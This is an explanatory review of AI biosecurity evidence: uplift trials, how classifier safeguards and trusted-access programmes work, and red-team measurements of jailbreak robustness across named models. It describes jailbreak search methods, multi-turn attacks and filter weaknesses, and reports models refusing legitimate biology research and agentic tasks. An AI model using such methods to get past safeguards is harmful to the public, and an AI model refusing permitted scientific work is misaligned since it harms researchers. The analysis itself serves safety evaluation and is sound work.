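In November 2026 the developer Reflection AI published a small trial alongside Beam, its first open-weight model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people with no scientific education beyond school had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a pandemic virus that scientists had already rebuilt. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. Nobody worked with the internet alone, so the trial can't show how much either model adds to a search engine.

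The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but nearly everyone scored zero (eight people with Kimi K3 and nine with Beam). One Kimi K3 user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average drops to about 1.1, and most of the difference between the models disappears. Reflection AI acknowledges the outlier and says the difference is not statistically significant. It still concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no internet-only group for comparison.

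Refusals may also have affected the comparison. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam also refused more often during the planning exercise, its users' low scores would partly reflect those refusals and not only the limits of its knowledge.

### Why the results differ

| Task | Time allowed | With a model | Comparison |
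|---|---|---|---|
| Core laboratory sequence | 8 weeks | 5.2% finished | 6.6% with internet only |
| Biology problems at a computer | Up to 13 hours for the longest | 4.16 times as accurate | Internet only |
| Plan to acquire a weapon | 2 days | 63% (Claude Opus 4) | 25% with internet only |
| Plan to reconstruct a virus | 5 hours | 0.4 points (Beam) | 6.6 points with Kimi K3 |

The age of the models explains little of the difference between the laboratory and computer-based results. Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic's planning trial also used Opus 4. The kind of task probably explains much more, because a model can write the graded answer in a written exercise, while in a laboratory someone still has to carry out its advice.

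A trial can also miss a model's effect if the task is too hard. When almost everyone fails, a model may help people get further without changing their final scores, which is called a *floor effect*. In the laboratory trial, 144 of the 153 participants did not complete the core sequence, and 17 of the 20 people in Reflection AI's trial scored zero. Anthropic's graders gave credit for partial success, and with the control group at 25%, there was plenty of room for a model to raise the score. The laboratory trial's step-by-step results can show progress that the headline result misses, so they are worth reading alongside it, even though they are less conclusive.

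People also differ in how well they use a model. The laboratory participants had four hours of training in using AI and sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a problem. Inexperience does not fully explain the results, because participants who used the models more did not do detectably better at cell culture. But the computer-based study also suggests that people do not get all the help a model can give, since its participants often did worse than the models could do alone.

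The spread between users may matter as much as the average for judging risk, because an attacker is unlikely to be a typical volunteer. Someone who has chosen such a project and worked at it for months might have more in common with the one Kimi K3 user who scored 56 than with the eight who scored zero. A trial that reports only group averages could hide the results most relevant to risk. However, one person is far too few to estimate how common such users are, and the score may have been luck.

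### Was hands-on skill the obstacle?

Many people read the laboratory result as support for the view that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and some of the evidence fits that view. The groups with and without AI models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that skills such as judging the health of cells by eye may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. During the trial, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models became more convinced that one would have helped.

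The cell culture results fit less well. The researchers had expected that task to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. DNA assembly was much harder for participants, and its first step, choosing the right pieces of DNA, can be done at a computer. It was also the only task on which the model group succeeded less often than the internet group.

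Researchers from SecureBio and RAND have since reviewed the model group's conversations and laboratory notebooks to see where that task went wrong, and found that the models often gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The original analysis counted 56 people as having requested the correct DNA, but only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that a lack of practical skill had stopped the rest. However, many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues counted 27 people whose last attempt used the wrong DNA and four more who had the right DNA but the wrong method, which left 29 people whose design could have worked.

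In the original count, 12 of 56 people (21%) got through the practical stage. Counting only the 29 who had a workable design raises the success rate to 41%. That figure may overstate how well everyone else would have done with a workable design, because people who chose the right design may also have been more careful at the bench. Even with a workable design, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill remained a real obstacle, though a smaller one than the first analysis implied. Part of what had looked like poor practical skill was the result of bad advice.

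The evidence only partly supports Brent and McKelvey, who doubt that attackers need much tacit knowledge. Those most reassured by the laboratory trial should also be cautious, because developers can fix the models' wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models cope better with badly written questions and no longer make several of the consequential mistakes the team had found. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. However, better advice may not improve laboratory work, and nobody has yet published a wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models.

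After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only a small change if Active Site repeated the trial. Their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would finish the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. In a group of 77, 7% is about five people, one more than in 2025. A trial of the same size could not reliably detect that difference. The forecasters had overestimated the 2025 result and may now have corrected too far.

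New trials have been slow to appear, more because of the time they take than the money. One of the laboratory trial's authors, writing for the evaluation organisation METR (2026), puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But it took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes a large trial about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on each release still predict how much models help people. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of wet-lab trials for more capable models.

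### People who already have training

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may depend on how much the user already knows. For example, a virologist who has never designed DNA sequences might gain more from a model than a complete beginner or a specialist in sequence design would.

Most of the direct evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns written work. In a 2025 trial, biologists with doctorates who used Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as an internet-only group when planning how to reconstruct a virus. In tests Anthropic published alongside Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 without one, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans were not fully viable.

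Even with years of training, experts wrote noticeably better plans with Mythos Preview than with the internet alone. Their scores were about 1.7 times as high, a gain of 27 percentage points. For novices with Opus 4, the ratio was 2.53 and the gain was 38 points. Neither comparison shows who gains more, because the tasks and marking schemes were different. The experts also started from a higher score, 0.37, so their ratio couldn't exceed about 2.7.

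There appears to be no published randomised trial of whether a model helps experts at the laboratory bench. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary research. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. Novices show the same contrast, but the study was a survey of how scientists work, not a controlled measure of how much a model helps.

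METR's contributor wants researchers to begin piloting trials with experts now, because such trials will be much harder to run. Teams of experts are difficult to recruit. When participants follow known procedures, researchers can check whether they produced the right cells or DNA, but success is harder to define when the task is to invent something new. The trials would also need closer oversight, since a team that succeeded might have created the kind of knowledge that the trial was supposed to help contain.

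## What safeguards keep a model from helping?

The novices in the eight-week laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, but the public usually reaches the leading models through several layers of protection. A developer can run these layers because the model is *hosted*, meaning it stays on the company's servers and users send it requests through a website or programming interface. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without most of these layers. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, but the layers described here are for models that have already learned it.

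### One request, layer by layer

Someone might ask a hosted model why a virus they are growing in cultured cells has a poor yield. Either a vaccine manufacturer or an attacker might have this problem.

Before a user asks anything, the developer knows something about the account, such as a payment method or an employer. It knows little else about most users, and none of this shows what they intend. Account checks also fail if someone uses another person's credentials. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked access keys, particularly those of organisations it has exempted from its filters.

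The first filter is a classifier guard, a separate detector that scores the request and can block it before the model writes anything. The guard uses only the text of the request, which may not show, for example, what a virus is for.

If the question gets through, the model may still decline to answer because of its refusal training. Unlike a filter, which can only block a question or let it through, a model can give general background and leave out the practical detail. But refusal training on its own is fairly easy to defeat. In May 2025 Anthropic said publicly known universal jailbreaks could get around it in most models of the time.

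A second filter scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts the answer off if the score gets too high. This can catch hazardous answers to innocent-looking questions. But the user keeps whatever has already appeared, and a filter that scores the answer without the question may mistake a hazardous answer for a harmless one. Software errors can also weaken the filter. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that during an early test at Anthropic, an error let people receive up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes) after the filter had flagged an answer.

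Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers over past conversations to catch what got past the filters. These can take longer because no user is waiting. By then the user already has the answer, but if a weapons project needs sustained advice, finding the user early could still prevent most of the help.

The developer can then suspend or ban the account. OpenAI has banned accounts over exchanges about poisons and biological weapons, according to Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. But a banned user may open another account or go to a competitor.

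In a rough test of the middle layers by Sharma and colleagues, classifiers reduced harmful answers far more than refusal training did. The researchers took a sample of prompts from people who had tried to break an early system and ran them on several versions of it. A helpful-only model gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and an output classifier to 0.5%. The starting figure is probably low because participants had often changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters.

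### How to build a classifier guard

Anthropic starts with a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, listing kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. In an example about chemistry, a user may ask about household chemicals or high-school chemistry, but not about acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the list of permitted topics, the classifier would tend to block anything that resembled the forbidden ones.

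A helpful-only model then writes questions covering all the categories, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply these synthetic examples by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreaks. They add harmless material collected from contractors, then train another language model on the result to tell harmful content from harmless. To cover a new threat, a developer can add a rule and generate more examples without waiting for a real attacker to provide them. The method's weakness is that invented questions may not resemble what people ask.

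The trained classifier produces a score. After each token k of an answer, it estimates the probability s_k that the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer at the first token where

s_k > c

and c is the blocking cut-off. A lower cut-off stops more attacks and also more legitimate users. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of cut-offs for the two filters. They kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying within set limits on false alarms.

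A developer can also deliberately set the cut-off on the cautious side. In a post about the cybersecurity classifiers for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic calls the extra range of requests this blocks a *safety margin*. Many of these requests are harmless and Anthropic would prefer to allow them, but blocking the whole range makes a dangerous request less likely to get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models and accepted more false alarms as a result. Developers of biology classifiers face the same choice.

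### Two generations of results

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the success rate of jailbreak attempts fell from 86% to 4.4% with the first generation of classifiers. These were automated attempts at ten questions about chemical weapons, so the figure doesn't give a determined person's chance of success. A person can also keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, 16 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. But reviewers could later find the string of blocked attempts.

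The classifiers raised the cost of running the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points. An early prototype had refused far more, about 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point increase applies only to rules about chemical weapons. With a broader set of CBRN rules, Sharma and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage design that needs less computation. A *probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes, checks every exchange and adds almost no computation. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier that examines the question and answer together, and the system decides using a weighted average of the two scores. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage only identifies which content is about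 biology.

Anthropic ran the new system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording what it would have blocked. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges sent to the second stage would therefore have been refused, so the probe could raise many false alarms without inconveniencing users. Anthropic puts the added computation at about 1%.

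The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, a few of which may have been harmful, although Anthropic calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The comparison with 0.38% also overstates the new design's advantage. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their own tests, it flagged only 0.073% of traffic, so training and calibration probably account for much of the reduction. The new design's saving in computing is clearer, since the rebuilt system needed nearly 30 times as much.

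An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Both teams found that the problem was worse for scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. In 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifiers it was about to release blocked 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test or the answers to them. It presented this as evidence of good coverage, but the test leaves out clearly hazardous material, and a virologist with a failed experiment might ask many of the same things. Retraining the classifiers against newly reported jailbreaks raised false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

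### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

Even a very accurate detector will block more legitimate requests than malicious ones if malicious requests are rare enough. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others, so it blocks 95 malicious requests and about 5,000 legitimate ones.

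| | Malicious | Legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| Blocked | 95 | about 5,000 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,994,900 |

Only 95 of roughly 5,095 blocked requests are malicious, or 1.9%. In general, if π is the share of requests that are malicious, t the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate requests it wrongly blocks, then

malicious share of blocked requests = πt ÷ (πt + (1 − π)f)

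When π is tiny, the result depends mostly on how f compares with π. The false-alarm rate in this example would have to fall to about one in 100,000, roughly a fiftieth of its current level, for half the blocked requests to be malicious.

False alarms would also affect some users more than others. If 1% of requests were about biology and all the false alarms occurred among them, biologists would lose about one request in twenty, although the false-alarm rate for the whole service would still be 0.05%.

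Blocking about 53 legitimate requests for each malicious one could still be worthwhile if most of the legitimate users lose only an hour and the malicious request could have contributed to a pandemic. Banning people after a single flag would be much harder to defend, since nearly everyone banned would be innocent. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but not as strong as they appear, because a virologist who studies the same pathogen every day may set off the same false alarm every day.

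### The cost of refusing too much

Safeguards sometimes block people who are trying to stop an outbreak. Digital Trends, again relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. The second-hand account doesn't specify what Claude refused or how much time the researchers lost, so it's unclear how serious the harm was. But people responding to an outbreak have urgent, detailed questions about dangerous pathogens, the kind a biology filter is most likely to block. According to the same article, OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to refuse large numbers of biology questions because public-health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

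A model could refuse every dangerous request by refusing everything, so a test of refusals needs to include harmless questions too. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureBio's benchmark, which includes both. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Of these, 249 concern a narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe, and a model should refuse them for all ordinary users, including scientists. Another 149 concern legitimate research with notable potential for misuse, which a model should discuss only with verified researchers. The remaining 144 are harmless and a model should always answer them, although the specialists deliberately wrote some to be close to the boundary.

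The team gave each prompt to 52 models ten times. On the two risky sets combined, DeepSeek-V3.1 refused the least, at 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, at 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also answered the fewest harmless questions, 76.3%, while most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused clustered in topics close to the boundary between harmless and risky, so it doesn't necessarily refuse a quarter of ordinary biology questions. Anthropic's older Claude Sonnet 4, which has the lighter ASL-2 protections, refused only 28.1% of the risky prompts.

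A model can refuse more dangerous requests without becoming less helpful with harmless ones. When the team tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in May and again in July 2026, its refusals of risky prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its score on harmless questions changed by no more than about two points. The rise coincided with refusals by the filters around the model, which had refused no prompts in May. Over the same period, the refusal rate for risky prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20. Because a developer can evidently change a model's safeguards a great deal without changing its name, a refusal score needs to include the test date.

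BioTIER tests models with direct questions, without jailbreaks, and counts any substantive answer as help, even if it is wrong. It therefore measures what a developer has chosen to withhold from someone who simply asks. Even without jailbreaks, most of the models answered every prompt on one risky theme, which the team does not name. This theme accounted for more than 40% of the failures of each of the four most cautious models.

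The balance seems worse for AI agents, which carry out research tasks rather than only answer questions. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, reports that models refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of tasks constructed as threats. When simply asked to do the work, they refused legitimate research more often than the threats. That would be a poor result for any filter, though it may partly reflect how well the testers had disguised the threats.

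A smaller developer can't necessarily solve the problem by adding a free classifier. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* compares several, and the best overall, Llama Guard 4, refused 22 of 40 legitimate tasks.

### Trusted access

If the wording of a request doesn't show whether it is legitimate, a developer can find out more about the person asking. Trusted access programmes give vetted users answers that the public version withholds. Anthropic lets some customers with a legitimate business need use its models without the real-time classifiers. Its staff manually check that each organisation is genuine, follows Anthropic's policies and keeps its information secure. OpenAI has a similar programme for selected institutions, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some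 researchers.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for trusted access to its general models. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply on their organisation's behalf, and describe research that fits its mission. The organisation must have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can withdraw access at any time.

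This approach addresses the base-rate problem by reducing false alarms. In the invented example, if vetted institutions sent 4,000 of the 5,000 legitimate requests that the detector blocked, exempting them would leave 1,000 false alarms. The developer could then make the public version safer by setting a stricter cut-off for everyone else, which would block fewer scientists than it would without the exemption.

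Some developers and researchers want to go further and offer the strongest biological abilities only to vetted users. Marshall and colleagues recommend this for their middle set of prompts, which covers legitimate research that is easy to misuse. OpenAI has restricted a whole model this way. Its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised model for biology and drug discovery. The model was first offered to approved business customers in the United States, and since September it has been open to eligible organisations worldwide. These organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved staff. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* adds that advanced AI should give an advantage to the people who prevent and detect biological threats,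 which vetted access can do by giving them the abilities first.

The case for restricting a specialised model is weaker if a public model is nearly as good. At its launch in April, GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on only six of the 11 tasks in one research benchmark. Keeping GPT-Rosalind from the public would do little for safety unless the general model also had strong safeguards.

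Vetting can also exclude people who have good reasons to ask. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, objects to blanket refusals for academics outside major research centres, which it describes as a particular problem for scientists in Brazil and other countries. One complaint can't show how common the problem is. Still, a small university laboratory may lack the staff to monitor insider threats that a large drug company probably already has.

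Vetting does not remove the risk of misuse either. Anthropic recognises that an attacker might win approval or steal an approved customer's key. It considers this unlikely because it monitors exempted customers and requires them to have good security. But most people who pass the vetting are trained scientists, so a single mistaken approval could matter more than many failures of the public filter.

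Someone who fails the vetting can also try another company's model. In the BioTIER tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. Its answers may have been worse than those of a leading model, but SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that the best closed models are only about four months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that is right, restricting a new ability to vetted users may keep it from everyone else for only a few months.

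## How are the safeguards tested?

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures how a model responds when someone asks directly for dangerous help. A person who wants a weapon may keep trying after a refusal, so developers also need to know how well their safeguards work against deliberate attempts to get past them. They test this by having people or automated systems attack the safeguards before a real attacker does.

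These tests have found large differences between companies. In July 2026, one group ran the same attacks on four leading models and found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them and none for the other two. But a red team may find nothing because the safeguards are strong or because the team is weak, and it can be hard to tell which.

### What a sound test requires

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans how to reassess them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Most of the work is in gathering the evidence, because someone has to write test requests, try to get the model to answer them, and grade the answers.

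A usage policy only tells people what they may not do, so UK AISI suggests turning each ban into a testable claim that the safeguards will prevent the banned use. Naming the expected attackers also helps, since safeguards that stop a novice with one evening might not stop a skilled team with several months. If the claim is vague, the developer can decide after the test what counts as a failure.

There is no agreed threshold for calling a jailbreak "universal". Cunningham and colleagues reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in their new classifier system, by which they meant one that consistently drew highly detailed answers to all of their target CBRN questions. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a lower threshold of 75% of the requests in one field. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common scale for rating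 jailbreaks, but the draft covers only cyberattacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

The description of the safeguards should include measures that block harmful answers, measures that keep attackers from getting access, and measures that keep the other two working over time. Most tests examine only the first kind and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out. A test can therefore make an attack look easier than it is if the developer would have banned a real attacker halfway through, or harder than it is if the developer offers the same model with weaker safeguards on another platform. GovAI's report recommends giving separate results for each major version on offer.

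Changing one setting in a product can affect how often attacks succeed. The technology company Cisco tested models on a range of general harms. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of extended attacks from 88% to roughly half that, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

The test requests need to resemble what an attacker would ask. Filters can easily block obvious requests, and a marker may mistake a harmless answer to an ambiguous request for a safeguard failure. Timm and colleagues wrote 360 requests, 72 for each of five fields (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). Half state a harmful aim openly, and the other half are technical questions with no stated aim, chosen because the information would have little legitimate use. Two specialists reviewed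 each technical question. They agreed less often on chemistry and explosives, where many of the same procedures have industrial uses.

A good test set includes harmless requests as well as hostile ones, as BioTIER does. Scale AI's *Fortress* pairs each of its more than 1,000 hostile prompts with a harmless one. Scale AI has published 500 of the hostile prompts and keeps the rest private so that developers can't train their models on the whole test.

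Once the red team has its answers, someone has to judge their quality, because a jailbroken model may seem to comply while giving vague or wrong information. The best check is to give the same requests to a helpful-only version of the model and compare the answers, which shows how much of the model's ability the attack recovered. Outside testers often can't do this because they don't have access to that version.

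The results also go out of date, as the BioTIER scores did, because attackers find new methods and developers change their filters. UK AISI therefore asks developers to plan regular reassessments. It also asks them to publish their reasons for thinking the safeguards are sufficient, with sensitive parts removed if necessary, though the developer still makes that judgment.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

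The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. It said these jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, which was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model without safeguards. A New York Times article from May 2026, republished by The Indian Express as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, still described major safety gaps in every leading model the institute had tested.

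If every system eventually fails, a test that records only success or failure can't show whether safeguards are improving. The institute therefore also measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. On the earlier system, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours and required a new attack. The institute describes this as about 40 times the effort.

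Davies (2025), the head of the institute's red team, calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. One reason is that each figure comes from a single search. If the time to a first success varied as randomly as the time a radioactive atom takes to decay, a 40-fold difference between two single searches would be compatible, at the 95% level, with a true difference of anywhere from about 1-fold (no difference) to 1,600-fold. Real searches are probably less random than that. There is also further evidence of improvement, because the expert could use a public attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second. Still, the evidence that safeguards improved is much stronger than the evidence that they improved 40-fold.

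Davies says that his red team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A newer system that takes as long to break as an older one may therefore have better safeguards, because the team attacking it was stronger. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. However, a novice might not have to develop one if somebody else published it.

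The improvement was also mostly confined to biology. Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests but about ten minutes for other harmful ones. The time also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours. More capable models were not much harder to attack. In a public competition the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the progress mainly to the effort companies put into their defences, which would also explain why biology, the field developers worry about most, is the best protected.

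By May 2026, the red team had gone on to get hacking tips from the latest version of ChatGPT in about six hours, according to The New York Times. That time can't be compared directly with the seven hours for biology, because the system and the requests were both different.

### The same attacks on four models

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, publishes the AI Security Leaderboard, which compares how well companies' models resist the same set of attacks. Unlike UK AISI, FAR.AI names the systems it compares.

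Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A computer chose 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The researchers tested all 1,500 on each model in three rounds. In the first round, a combination had to work on at least half of eight requests in a field. Combinations that passed then had to work on half of 24 new requests, and finally on 75% of all 72. This saved the expense of running every combination on the full set.

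| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The raw counts understate the value of expertise, because the expert made only half as many attempts. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one field, compared with 6.3% of the random ones, a 12-fold difference. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates were 46% and 1.8%, a 26-fold difference. A developer that had tested Gemini with only a few dozen random combinations might easily have found none that were universal.

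The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in any of the four models, probably in part because all four companies have filters outside the model that cover biology. When the researchers submitted the requests without a jailbreak, these filters blocked at least 80% of the biological ones for every model. For explosives, the filters around Claude Fable 5 blocked every request, while those around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none. But outside filters can't fully explain the differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped hardly any of the plain chemical requests before they reached the model, and it still yielded no universal jailbreak for chemistry.

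A company can also improve its safeguards in one field and neglect the others. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in xAI's older Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as its predecessor or worse. Without a jailbreak, it answered seven of the 36 technical questions about radiological and nuclear weapons at least once in ten tries.

FAR.AI has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on this test. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably gets useful help with CBRNE weapons or cyberattacks from it. The standard is deliberately low, and some companies already use defences that meet it. A model that passes may still be insecure, but if it fails, its developer could have fixed the weaknesses with publicly described methods. The standard could still be useful, because how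 easily an attacker gets help may depend on the worst-defended capable model.

The cost depends on the attacker's goal. The $58 and $278 figures appear to be averages, the cost of the whole search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding one jailbreak for a particular field and confirming that it was reliable. For fields outside biology, they estimated $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round would pay up to $6,200 for Gemini. All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend.

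FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every field tested. The technical report supports only a weaker claim. It counted a jailbreak towards that figure if it was universal in any one field, and none of the random jailbreaks was universal in biology.

### What zero finds can rule out

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 attempts, but a small share of the untried combinations might still work. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in *n* random attempts would be

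(1 − p)ⁿ

With *n* = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003, so the test rules out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above roughly 0.3%. (In general, zero finds in *n* attempts puts this upper limit at about 3 ÷ *n*.) With more than 100 million possible combinations, a 0.3% success rate would mean more than 300,000 working jailbreaks. The true number could also be zero, and the random search gives no way to tell which.

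The expert's 500 failures are more informative, because expert guidance raised the success rate 12-fold and 26-fold against the two weaker models. If 0.3% of random combinations worked against Claude Fable 5 and expertise helped as much as it did against those models, the expert should have found between 18 and 39 universal jailbreaks. The expert found none, which suggests that the true rate for random combinations is well below 0.3%. This reasoning fails if the expert's experience was less useful against stronger safeguards, which is quite possible.

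FAR.AI uses the same 3 ÷ *n* limit to estimate the cost of jailbreaking the two stronger models. It is 95% confident that an attacker using this method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. But this is an average cost, and some attackers would spend much less. At a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 attempts on average, yet about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100, for less than a third of the money. The report also gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and field where it found no universal jailbreak, even though its method depends on each model's prices, so the figure is best read as the limit of what this test could measure.

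The same arithmetic applies to human red-teaming. Cunningham and colleagues report that people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking their new classifier system without finding a universal jailbreak. If every hour offered the same chance of success, this result would imply that finding one takes at least about 570 hours on average. In practice the chance varies, because people learn as they go and one gifted attacker may achieve more than a hundred ordinary ones.

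### When the attacker can adapt

Timm and colleagues fixed every attack in advance, so a failed attempt could not guide the next one. They left out methods that adjust to the model's replies because running them takes far more resources, but note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. This omission therefore matters most for the two models in which the researchers found nothing. They call those models' safeguards "still imperfect", though much stronger than earlier versions.

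Cisco's tests show how much adapting an attack can change its success rate. Cisco tried about 30,000 single prompts on 15 closed models from five companies, along with nearly 7,000 attacks that developed over a conversation. Against Google's Gemini 3 Pro, about 18% of single prompts and 73% of conversational attacks succeeded. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%. Anthropic's models were the best at refusing single prompts but failed in 11% to 16% of conversational attacks. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest failure rate in conversations, about 8%. Ranking the models by their single-prompt scores would therefore give the wrong order for conversational attacks. The tests covered general harms, so the percentages don't apply to weapons requests, which developers guard against more heavily.

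Cisco has also tested biology. In July 2026, Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Cisco's researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained potentially dangerous answers. FAR.AI's random search in the same month found no universal jailbreak in biology. The two results are compatible because Cisco's researchers could adapt their approach and needed only some dangerous answers, whereas a universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's test had to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. FAR.AI's measure is more relevant to an attacker who needs sustained help, but Cisco's result shows that a model that scores well on it may still give some dangerous answers.

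The newest public comparison is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. It also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which is based on reporting by TechCrunch. The article doesn't give figures for this finding.

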